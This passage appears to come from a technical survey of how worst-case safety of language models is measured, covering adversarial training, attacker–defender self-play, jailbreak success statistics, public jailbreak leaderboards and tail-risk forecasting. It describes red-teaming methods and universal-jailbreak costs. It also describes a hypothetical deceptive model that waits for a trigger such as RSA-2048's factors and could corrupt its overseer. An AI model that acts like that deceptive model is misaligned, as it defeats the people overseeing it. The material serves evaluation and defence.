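Even the lower bound can be too high, because a search has to estimate p(x) from the answers it observes. If it tries 10,000 prompts once each, and each has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, about 100 will produce one and appear to have a 100% success rate. Retesting those prompts corrects this error, but it doesn't correct a classifier that wrongly rates answers as harmful, so people also have to check some of the answers.

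Perez and colleagues say that a search that finds no failures is evidence of low risk on the distribution of questions tested, and that their method can't find every possible oversight. If 500,000 random questions produced no failure, a tester could be 95% confident that fewer than about six in a million questions from that distribution would produce one. But the tested model could still fail every time on a prompt that the red-team model almost never writes.

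More computation may uncover further failures only slowly. Christiano imagines that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. A year of searching would then find 24 failures, and a thousand years would find only ten more. The real world is far more complex than any training process, so he thinks people will probably run into failures the search missed.

### Training on the finds

Suppose the red-team model has produced a collection of prompts, Q. Adversarial training adds them to the ordinary data, D, and minimizes

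$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\ell(x)]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[\ell(x)]$$

where ℓ(x) is the model's loss on prompt x and λ is the share of the training data that comes from the search. This is still an average, but over a new mixture of prompts. It matches worst-case training only if the search is complete, so that Q always includes whichever prompts are currently worst and gives them enough weight.

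Suppose a model has 100 separate weaknesses, each with a prompt that always produces a harmful answer. The search finds 95 of them, and training fixes only those. The known attacks no longer work, and an attacker who tries one of the original 100 prompts at random fails 95% of the time. But the maximum of p(x) is still 1, and an attacker who knows any of the other five prompts succeeds every time. Training might instead generalize and fix those five as well, but the score on the known attacks would be the same either way.

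If a red-team model narrows until most of Q consists of variations on one attack, training mostly targets a single weakness. The red-team model's measured success rate can then fall sharply while the other weaknesses stay as they were.

### Training attacker and defender together

Some recent systems train the two models in turns, so that the search follows the defender's changes. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, describe this as a game in which the attacker's policy π_A writes prompts and the defender's policy π_D answers them:

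$$\min_{\pi_A}\ \max_{\pi_D}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_A,\;y\sim\pi_D(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)]$$

A reward model scores each answer between −1 and 1. A negative score means that the answer is unsafe, and a plain refusal scores 0. If the game between attacker and defender reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own policy, the defender is provably safe on every prompt.

In the proof, the defender can always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium can't be below 0. If some prompt had an average score below 0, the attacker could send only that prompt and push the defender's average below 0. But at equilibrium the attacker can't gain by changing what it sends, so no such prompt exists.

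This guarantee concerns the average answer to each prompt. If good answers score 1 and harmful ones −1, a prompt could still get a harmful answer half the time. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) rules this out by requiring the defender to respond as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Replacing a negative-scoring answer with a refusal always raises the average, so the defender's best response never includes a negative-scoring answer. At this stricter equilibrium, every answer the defender can give is safe.

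Both theorems describe an end point that training doesn't reach. A language model can't rule out bad answers entirely, and "safe" means only that the reward model rates an answer as safe. Wen and colleagues call the exact equilibrium generally intractable. Their software freezes one side, trains the other to raise its average reward, and then switches. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) adds that the two sides' objectives aren't exactly opposed. For instance, its attacker loses reward for trivial prompts, but this penalty doesn't make the defender safer.

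Training both the attacker and the defender helped in practice. In Liu, Jiang and colleagues' tests, this produced attacks 17.8% more varied than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. It also reduced attack success by up to 95% on models that had already had safety training. That figure is the largest reduction across several models and 14 benchmarks, and it reflects how often known kinds of attack succeed, not how a model behaves on the worst prompt.

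*Active Attacks* (2025) used a similar idea to improve the search, periodically retraining the target so that old attacks stopped earning rewards. It reports a relative gain in cross-attack success of more than 400 times over earlier methods. Since a success rate can't exceed 100%, the baseline rate must have been below 0.25%.

But retraining the defender doesn't reliably keep the attacks varied. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained both the attacker and defender with GRPO, and the attacks became less varied. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reproduced this in three runs with a 14-billion-parameter attacker rewarded only for success. By the end, attacks on the same harmful request differed in meaning and wording only 61% to 63% as much as they had at the start. The share of requests for which the first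 attack worked rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%.

Longer attacks explain part of the drop in spread. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, they kept 68% to 72% of their spread. He also chose when to stop the experiment after seeing interim results. But other measures suggested that the attacks became less varied too. One family of attacks accounted for 14% of successes early in training and 63% near the end.

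His follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), looked for the cause. After the attacker's 12th update, the attacks kept 50% of their spread against a fixed defender and 89% against one that was also learning. Updating the defender therefore delayed the narrowing, which fits Liu, Jiang and colleagues' finding, but didn't prevent it. Attacks that most resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled earlier failures, so a reward for success alone kept pushing the attacker toward what had already worked. Each condition had only one run, so the exact figures could easily change.

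### The injury classifier

The best-known attempt to use adversarial training for very high reliability predates these systems. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used injuries to fictional characters as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. The system had to read three sentences of a story and write one more without introducing an injury to any character.

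A language model with 2.7 billion parameters proposed sentences, and a classifier with 304 million parameters scored each one for injury. The system rejected any sentence that scored above a threshold and sampled another. To choose the threshold, Ziegler and colleagues asked people to compare filtered and unfiltered sentences. They lowered it as far as they could while remaining confident that people would prefer the filtered version at least 48% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. They chose thresholds between 0.0017 and 0.0021, so low that the filter rejected about a quarter of harmless texts.

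The researchers then attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it after each. Contractors first wrote injurious texts that the classifier accepted. GPT-3 then paraphrased those texts to produce many more. In the last round, contractors used a tool that showed which words most affected the score and suggested replacements. By the end, about 11% of the training examples came from these attacks. The total number of examples stayed the same, so any improvement came from the new mixture, not extra data.

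| Measure | Before | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injurious texts missed, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The 2,447 injurious texts came from a random test set of 100,033. A tester sampling at random would therefore have to label about 50,000 texts to find one that the classifier missed, while a contractor with the tool could write one in under half an hour. The gap is so large that one can infer almost nothing about the worst case here from the average.

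Adversarial training didn't measurably change average performance, which was already excellent because of the strict threshold. With only two or three misses per classifier, the test could have detected only a large change. The training did make attacks harder, including attacks the classifier hadn't seen. The final classifier caught most of the texts that had fooled earlier classifiers. Texts that fooled the final classifier usually fooled the earlier ones too, which suggests that training removed old weaknesses without adding many new ones.

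Still, doubling the attacker's time is a small gain for a system that should never fail. The failures contractors found in the final classifier seemed less severe, but only one researcher judged this, rating ten texts per classifier. When the researchers attacked that classifier themselves with the tool, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* says the team fell short of its goal of building a system that, as far as the team could tell, never produced an injury.

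The classifier was small, and a larger one would probably do much better. But Ziegler and colleagues expected larger models to have the same problem, because they would still misunderstand some things that people understand.

### Christiano's three routes

Christiano, who first proposed the injury project, had described three routes to good worst-case performance in 2018: adversarial training, verification and transparency. Verification means proving that no input makes the model behave badly. Transparency means understanding a model's internal workings well enough to predict when it would fail. He wanted to rule out only failures in which a model uses its abilities to do something actively harmful, not honest mistakes.

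Verification would avoid incomplete search, because a proof covers every input. But it is hard to prove anything about large networks, and a proof needs an exact definition of bad behavior, which nobody has for most harms. Christiano suggests using a slow but trusted model of a human overseer as the definition.

He is more hopeful about transparency. Training makes a model competent only at things it does during training, so any part that could pursue harm intelligently must be doing something on the training data, where researchers can examine it. He also warns against repeatedly training on whatever they find, because that might remove only the failures people can understand.

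Adversarial training has to find every way a model could fail, because a single missed failure could cause a catastrophe. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah accepts that a well-informed adversary might find them all, but objects that it is hard to show convincingly that it has. He regards the lack of an exact definition as close to fatal for verification, and thinks transparency adds protection but no guarantee.

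They also disagree about how much checking a worst-case guarantee would need. Shah expects it to take many times more checks than training does, with the ratio growing as the environment becomes more complex. Christiano replies that this depends on the property. If avoiding catastrophe is easy and the model's main task is hard, checking for catastrophe may add little work. The injury experiment doesn't settle this, because recognizing every possible injury in a story took most of a small classifier's capacity.

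### Describing inputs that nobody can construct

Even an excellent adversary can't write some of the prompts that would trigger bad behavior. Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) gives the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody had published at the time. A deceptive model could behave well until it sees those factors in a prompt. It could check them with one multiplication, but an adversary would have to factor the number to trigger the bad behavior. A model could also wait for evidence that the date is later than anything in its training data.

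The proposal, which builds on an idea of Christiano's, is to relax the adversary's task. Instead of writing the prompt, the adversary only describes a class of prompts, such as "any prompt that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then estimates how likely the model is to behave unacceptably on a prompt of that class. Hubinger weights this by how likely such prompts are in use, and penalizes the model according to

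$$\max_{\alpha}\ P(x\in\alpha)\cdot P(\text{unacceptable behavior}\mid x\in\alpha)$$

where α is a class of prompts and x is a prompt that the model will meet after release. If one prompt in a billion belongs to the class and the model always misbehaves on it, the product is one in a billion. The weighting also disposes of unfair descriptions, such as "prompts that would make any model cause harm", as long as such prompts are extremely unlikely to occur.

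Ordinary testing can't replace this step. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably on m training inputs and will meet n more after release, all drawn from the same distribution. If every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, the chance of at least one failure after release is n/(m + n + 1), or about 50% when m and n are both a million. Even this weak guarantee doesn't hold if the model fails only when it sees a signal that was absent from training, because the inputs after release then come from a different distribution.

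The overseer can't run the model on a prompt that nobody can write, so it has to judge from the model's internal workings. Relaxed adversarial training depends on transparency tools good enough to expose a model that is trying to evade them. Hubinger's overseer is also a more capable system built from the model itself, so a misaligned model could corrupt its own inspection. He suggests building the overseer from an earlier version that developers trust, and checking the model often enough to catch misalignment before the model can deceive that version.

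## What do safety scores hide when they are averages?

Testers usually summarize a model's responses to harmful requests and attacks as an attack success rate (ASR). With one try per request, the ASR is the average probability of eliciting a harmful response, so it doesn't show whether the model always complies with a few requests or occasionally complies with all of them. An attacker who can retry has very different odds in the two cases.

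### From one try to a thousand

If tries are independent, at least one of N tries at request x works with probability 1 − (1 − p(x))ᴺ, by the same formula as for pass@k. ASR@N is the average of this probability over requests:

$$\text{ASR@}N=\mathbb{E}_x\big[1-(1-p(x))^N\big]$$

With N = 1 this is the average of p(x). For larger N it also depends on how p(x) varies between requests. The table compares three models that all have an ASR of 1% with one try.

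| Tries per request | Every request has p = 1% | p follows Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 1% of requests always work, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% | 1% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 37% | 1% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 50% | 1% |

The Beta distribution is a family of distributions for a quantity between 0 and 1. Its parameters, α and β, set the shape, and its mean is α/(α + β), so Beta(0.1, 9.9) has a mean of 1%. Under this distribution, half of the requests work less than once in 16,000 tries, while about one in 40 works more than 10% of the time. Real tests often find a similar mix of requests that almost never work and requests that work far more often.

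The outer columns show the two extremes for a given average. ASR@N is highest when every request is equally risky and lowest when some requests always produce a harmful answer and the rest never do, because further tries at a request add nothing once it has produced a harmful answer. A published ASR of 1% is therefore compatible with any ASR@1000 between 1% and nearly 100%.

### Ten thousand answers per request

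Angell and colleagues measured how much real models change as N grows. They tested five safety-trained models on the same 313 harmful requests, none of which used a jailbreak. Two of the five were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, whose order reversed after about 1,000 answers per request. A separate model trained to judge harmfulness scored each answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

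| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B complied with five requests and Phi-4 with three, a difference that could easily be chance. With 10,000 answers per request, the gap between them was 47 percentage points. Olmo-3-7B complied with one request when sampled once and with 56 when sampled 10,000 times.

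The right-hand column is harder to interpret for two reasons. The temperature rose from 0 to 1 along with the number of answers, so repetition alone may not explain the whole increase. The results are also very sensitive to the judge's errors. If it wrongly rated just two safe answers in 100,000 as harmful, about 18% of requests would appear to fail within 10,000 answers, enough to account for Olmo's entire result. For such errors alone to produce Llama-3.1-8B's 74%, the rate would have to be nearly 14 in 100,000.

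Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording, with no attempt to deceive the model, can change a request's elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. Even an accurate estimate for one wording therefore doesn't reliably predict how the model handles that request in use.

Sampling this much takes a lot of compute. At 10,000 answers per request, the test requires 3.13 million answers from each model, and a failure with a probability of one in 10,000 still appears only about once per request. To reduce the compute required, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, an old statistical method for estimating the probability of rare events. It involves sampling from a different process in which the event is common, then correcting for the difference.

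They first made an unsafe version of each model. To do this, they recorded the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples and took the difference between the two averages. Adding this difference to the activations while the model writes makes harmful answers more likely. They then sampled answers y₁, …, y_k from the unsafe version, q, and estimated the original model's elicitation probability as

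$$\hat p(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\pi(y_i|x)}{q(y_i|x)}\,h(y_i)$$

where π is the original model and h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the unsafe version gives a particular harmful answer once in 100 tries and the original gives it once in a million. Each time that answer appears, it counts as only one ten-thousandth of a harmful answer.

The estimate is right on average, but it can be very noisy when the two versions differ too much, because a few answers get enormous weights. Angell and colleagues kept the versions close by blending their predictions, or by having the unsafe version generate only the opening of each answer and the original generate the rest. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 samples were enough to measure probabilities of around one in 10,000.

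The method requires access to a model's activations and to the exact probabilities of its answers, so outside testers who can only send prompts to a commercial model can't use it.

### Predicting a thousand tries from a hundred

Those testers can instead extrapolate from a smaller number of tries. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, do this with a method called SABER. They assume that p(x) follows a Beta distribution across requests. The share of requests that withstand all N tries is then

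$$1-\text{ASR@}N=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}\approx\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The exact formula gives the 37% in the table for Beta(0.1, 9.9) and 1,000 tries.

In this approximation, α controls how quickly the share of requests that have not yet succeeded falls with repeated tries. If α is 1, doubling the number of tries halves that share. If α is 0.1, halving it takes about 1,000 times as many tries. A small α means that many requests have a probability of success very close to zero on each try.

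SABER tries each request n times and finds the values of α and β that best explain how often each one worked. It then scales up the measured result:

$$\text{ASR@}N\approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

In the Beta(0.1, 9.9) example, ASR@100 is 21.7%. The prediction for 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.783 × 0.1^0.1, or 37.8%, and the true value is 37.3%.

In Feng and colleagues' experiments, predictions of ASR@1000 from 100 tries per request had an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 instead of 1.66 for the same test, but either figure is a large improvement.) They also found that the ranking of attacks can depend on the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes random changes to a request had a lower success rate than the ADV-LLM attack on one try, but a higher one by 15 tries.

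The method's main weakness is in handling requests that rarely or never work. A request that works once in 10,000 tries will show no success in 100 tries about 99% of the time, so the data usually can't distinguish it from one that never works. The method instead relies on an assumed Beta distribution to estimate how many requests of each kind there are, and that distribution implies that every request works eventually. If a filter blocked some requests completely, the true curve would level off while the predicted one kept rising. The formula also treats tries as independent, so it doesn't cover an attacker who learns from each refusal.

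### Successes that were only luck

Counting a request as broken if any attempt succeeds can also overstate the danger. This takes the maximum of the judge's verdicts, so it selects for the judge's mistakes, just as best-of-n selects for a reward model's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, a model that never gives a harmful answer will appear to fail on about 63% of requests within 100 attempts.

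*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares several judges on eight attacks against three open models. One judge, keyword matching, counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success. By this standard, translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic was the most successful attack, with an average success rate of 96.0%. When the judge was a language model that also checked how specific and convincing each answer was, the same attack's average fell to 2.7%, the lowest of the eight. For one target model, 31 of the 50 answers the researchers reviewed had only translated the request back into English.

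Nguyen and colleagues also sent Llama 2 the same 50 harmful requests without any attack. Both judges found no successes when the model gave one answer per request. With 100 answers per request, keyword matching gave an ASR of 100% and the language-model judge gave 50%. Some of those answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request, but even the lower figure suggests that one refusal is weak evidence of what happens after many tries. It is hard to know how much of that 50% is real without checking the answers by hand.

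A judge model running at a temperature above 0 can also give different verdicts on the same answer. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested four attacks on five models and counted a jailbreak as successful only if such a judge returned ten "harmful" verdicts in a row. Compared with relying on one verdict, this lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. For the PAIR attack, the rate fell from 96% to 80%. At temperature 0, the stricter rule made no difference, so noise in the judge explains the drop. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same. The evaluation set had only ten prompts, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

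When only one of ten answers to a prompt is judged harmful, it matters whether that answer was harmful or the judge made a mistake. If it was harmful, an attacker can repeat the prompt until the model gives such an answer again, so leaving it out of the score would hide a real risk. Repeating the prompt does not make a harmless answer dangerous if the judge was wrong.

Requiring unanimous verdicts removes many attacks wrongly counted as successful, but also some that did succeed. If a judge's mistakes are independent and it recognizes a harmful answer 90% of the time, it will do so ten times in a row only 35% of the time. If it is equally accurate on safe answers, a majority of nine verdicts would be right about 99.9% of the time. Repeating the judgment doesn't help with mistakes that a judge makes every time, like counting translations as successful attacks.

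### When every answer has to be right

An attacker may need only one success in many tries. A company that relies on a model to follow a safety rule needs the model to follow it every time, so the useful score is pass^k, the probability that the model follows the rule in all k attempts.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured how much this requirement changes the results of leading models. Its 544 questions are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the researchers asked 18 models each question repeatedly.

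The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and they solved every family of question variants at least once within four tries. When a family counted only if the model got every variant right on every try, their average fell to 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Another model solved nearly all the families at least once but got only 18.6% of them completely right.

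The drop is smaller than it would be if mistakes were spread evenly. With four tries at each of four variants, a model that made mistakes independently 3% of the time would get all 16 answers right for only 61% of families. The mistakes must therefore cluster in particular families, and 73% of wrong answers did involve visual perception. Because they cluster, anyone deploying the model may be able to avoid using it for the tasks where it is unreliable, but an average of 97% doesn't identify those tasks.

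These questions don't test safety. The researchers also chose the original questions partly because at least one of a panel of models had failed them, so the results probably overstate how often the best models fail on ordinary easy questions. But the same arithmetic applies to safeguards. A model that refuses dangerous requests 97% of the time may refuse some of them however they are worded and comply with others whenever someone rephrases them.

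### What public trackers report

Public trackers measure different aspects of safety. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports the "chance of a break within one attempt" for its tests of chemical and biological misuse. In its November 2026 reports, that chance was 1.4% for chemical misuse and 2.9% for biological misuse with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% with Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

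These figures are averages over attempts, so they don't determine how often repeated attempts would succeed. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts at each chemical request could succeed on anywhere from 1.4% to 76% of the requests with GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 5.7% to nearly 100% with Gemini 4 Neon. Astra would probably still do better, but the one-attempt scores don't guarantee it.

An average over attempts can also hide differences between attackers, as in Gray Swan's public red-teaming competitions. Gray Swan counts 4,508 participants, 5.7 million attempts and 157,308 breaks, a success rate of 2.8% per attempt. If every participant had made the average of about 1,260 attempts, with the same chance of success each time, almost all of them would have broken a model. Yet 74% never did. Many of them probably made only a few attempts, and some of the participants who succeeded were probably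 much more skilled. In either case, the 2.8% average doesn't describe the attackers who matter most.

The research nonprofit FAR.AI instead estimates the cost of finding an attack that works reliably. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They assembled attacks at random from 67 known techniques and estimated how much an attacker would spend on average before finding a universal one. If they found none, they reported a statistical lower bound on the cost.

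In July 2026, 63 of 1,000 random combinations were universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, at an estimated cost of $58 each. Eighteen were universal jailbreaks for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $278 each. None worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for either model this way, if one exists, would probably cost more than $14,000.

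Under this measure, the attacker searches for the attack with the highest average success over a domain's requests. An attack that always works on one catastrophic request but never on any other would therefore not count.

The two trackers' measures can disagree even when the test is the same. Suppose that on one model, one attack in 20 works on every request and the rest never work, while on a second model, every attack works on a different 5% of requests. A single attempt has a 5% chance of breaking either model, but only the first has a universal jailbreak, which a random search will find after 20 attacks on average. The first model is much easier to exploit for someone who wants help with a long project, because the same attack keeps working.

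The attack costs FAR.AI published also depend on the attacker's skill. When experts chose the combinations, 385 of 500 were universal for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so an expert would probably spend less. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to a model's answers, which could succeed where fixed prompts fail.

Effort can also be measured in time. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute, reported that testers had broken every system they tried. With unlimited effort, the ASR would therefore be 100% for all of them, but the time needed varied widely. For some models, it rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months. These results are a year old, but they show why effort can still distinguish models when the success rate no longer does.

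A single score can also become outdated, because developers may change a model or its safeguards after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests with 542 biology prompts. Most models' results stayed fairly steady between early October and early November 2026, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57% in early November. This change made the model more useful, but a score measured at launch would also not reflect a later change that made a model more dangerous.

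### Reporting distributions and expected harm

No single number can replace the others, because each answers a different question.

| Number | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| ASR with one try | How often does one attempt at a typical request work? |
| ASR@N | For what share of requests does at least one of N attempts work? |
| pass^k | How often does the system get all k attempts right? |
| Cost of a universal jailbreak | How much does it cost to find one attack that works on most requests in a domain? |
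| Time to a break | How long does a skilled tester need to break the model? |

Nguyen and colleagues recommend that researchers define success explicitly, give every attack the same number of answers, check their judges and report how failures accumulate over repeated attempts. Monteuuis and colleagues want papers to state how many verdicts a success required, because the results aren't comparable otherwise. A curve of ASR@N at 1, 100 and 10,000 tries would be enough to distinguish the three models in the first table. Publishing the estimated p(x) for each request, with its margin of error, would be better still, because readers could then calculate the statistic that fits their use.

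Even a full distribution of success rates treats all requests as equally important. If a test includes both email scams and nerve agents, each counts as one request. One remedy is to weight them by expected harm:

$$\text{expected harm}=\sum_x f(x)\,p(x)\,c(x)$$

where f(x) is how often attackers try request x in a year and c(x) is the harm from one success. Suppose attackers ask for help with a scam 1,000 times a year, 10% of attempts work, and each success costs victims $10,000. The expected harm is $1 million a year. If they ask for help with a weapon ten times a year, one attempt in 10,000 works, and a success causes $1 billion of damage, the expected harm is also $1 million. An ASR would rate the scam as 1,000 times worse, at 10% compared with 0.01%.

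Expected harm is still an average, and the risk analyst Paté-Cornell (2025) calls it a simple but insufficient definition of risk. It may suit someone who cares about average losses, but a risk-averse decision maker gives more weight to the extremes. In the example, the scams cost close to $1 million every year, while the weapon causes no damage in about 999 years out of 1,000 and $1 billion in the other. A report could show this difference by giving the probability that a year's losses exceed each of several levels. The probability of losing more than $10 million in a year is practically zero for the scams and 0.1% for the weapon.

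Such figures are only as accurate as the estimates behind them. Testers can measure p(x), but f(x) and c(x) depend on what attackers will do and how much damage they can cause, and estimates of these may be off by a factor of a thousand. Publishing the three quantities separately would let readers replace an assumption they reject without repeating the test.

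## How can a small test predict the worst of a billion uses?

A model that passes a long test without failing probably has a low failure rate, but the rate needn't be zero. A model with failure rate p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. Testers who see no failures can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

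Ten thousand tests without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of 0.03%, or 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Lowering that figure to one would take three billion tests without a failure, three times the number of uses. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman et al., 2026) warns that events developers never saw are likely to become prominent at this scale.

To make better predictions, testers need more information than a count of passes and failures. Researchers have looked for it in weaker versions of the model, in how close each test came to a failure, and in the network's internal workings.

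### Learning from weaker versions

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) studied a simulated humanoid robot that had to stand without falling. After 300,000 training episodes, a typical agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester running random episodes would need more than the 300,000 used in training to have a 95% chance of seeing a fall.

The agent had fallen much more often early in training, and the researchers used those falls to train a second network to predict the chance of a fall from the robot's starting position. To find a failure in the final agent, the software drew many starting positions, tried the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent fell. For a typical agent this took 33 episodes instead of 110,000. In a driving simulator, where a failure meant hitting a wall, it took five instead of 1,000.

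A tester who finds one failure still doesn't know how common failures are. To estimate the rate, Uesato and colleagues tested risky positions more often and used importance sampling to correct for this. They needed 15,000 episodes to get within a factor of three of the humanoid's true failure rate 95% of the time, compared with 510,000 for random testing. They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent. Random testing found no falls in 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those 36. The new method picked an agent more than three times as reliable as the one random testing picked.

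This works only if the final agent fails in ways related to the failures of its weaker versions. If the final agent has a new weakness, the second network may rate the positions that expose it as safe, and the software will rarely try them. The estimate will then usually be too low.

### Forecasting from near-failures

A language model that refuses a request once may still have a measurable chance of complying on another try. Jones and colleagues call this chance the elicitation probability, p(x), and use it to forecast failures that did not appear in testing. In their main experiments, p(x) is the probability that the model writes one fixed sentence containing dangerous information. They can calculate even a very small p(x) from the model's word probabilities, without waiting for the model to write the sentence.

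They convert each probability to a score:

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

The score rises with p. It is −2.63 for a probability of one in a million, −1.53 for 1% and 0.37 for 50%. Write S(ψ) for the share of prompts that score above ψ. The researchers take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line:

$$\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b$$

The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer. The most dangerous of n prompts should be about as bad as the threshold for the top 1/n of all prompts, so they set S to 1/n and solve for the score and its probability:

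$$\psi_n=-\frac{\log n+b}{a},\qquad p_n=e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

(The paper prints a minus sign before b, but the line above it in the derivation gives a plus.)

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts the highest elicitation probability is one in 100,000 and the tenth highest is one in a million. A line through those two points gives these forecasts:

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the most dangerous one |
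|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 780 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 47 |

Extending the line magnifies small differences in the test results. If the highest probability had been two in 100,000, the forecast for a billion prompts would be one in 12. Fitting the line to ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

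The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random draws. For a wide range of distributions, the distribution of the maximum approaches one of three standard forms. One of these is the Gumbel distribution, and in its tail log S is nearly a straight line. Jones and colleagues expected their scores to follow the Gumbel form by analogy with how language models improve during training, but they have no proof.

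Even if the maximum score follows a Gumbel distribution, log S may not be a straight line. The maximum of normally distributed scores approaches a Gumbel distribution, but their log S keeps bending downward, so a straight line would predict too much risk. This may be one reason why the forecasts are more often too high than too low. When Jones and colleagues used the method to decide which of two red-team models to run, the overestimates grew as they forecast further ahead.

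### Three risks and how well the forecasts did

The fitted line leads to forecasts of three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts:

$$\max_{i\le n}\,p(x_i)$$

The behavior frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. It measures how common prompts are that produce the behavior routinely. The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each of the n prompts once:

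$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-p(x_i)\big)$$

Aggregate risk can be high even when no single prompt is likely to cause a failure. If each of a billion prompts has an elicitation probability of one in 100 million, the worst-query risk is tiny and the behavior frequency is zero. But the model would fail about ten times on average, and the aggregate risk is above 99.99%.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on the prompts about 19 dangerous substances, mostly using samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict results for 10,000 or more. They compared their forecasts with what they call the log-normal method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores and so extrapolates from typical prompts as well as dangerous ones. The table shows the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

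| Quantity | Line through the top ten | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Of the misuse forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The line underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. An underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

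An average error of 1.7 is still a factor of 50. Across all the worst-query tests, 72% of the line's forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were off by a typical factor of 3,000 or more. Most of the probabilities were so small that the absolute errors averaged less than 0.02, but small probabilities matter over a billion uses. Larger tests reduced the average error, from 2.0 with 100 prompts to 1.3 with 1,000.

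The fixed sentence also misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers per prompt and checked whether a key term appeared anywhere. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the most dangerous prompt would succeed in more than half its tries.

As in red-teaming, the highest of many sampled estimates are high partly by luck, so testers should collect fresh answers to the top prompts before fitting a line.

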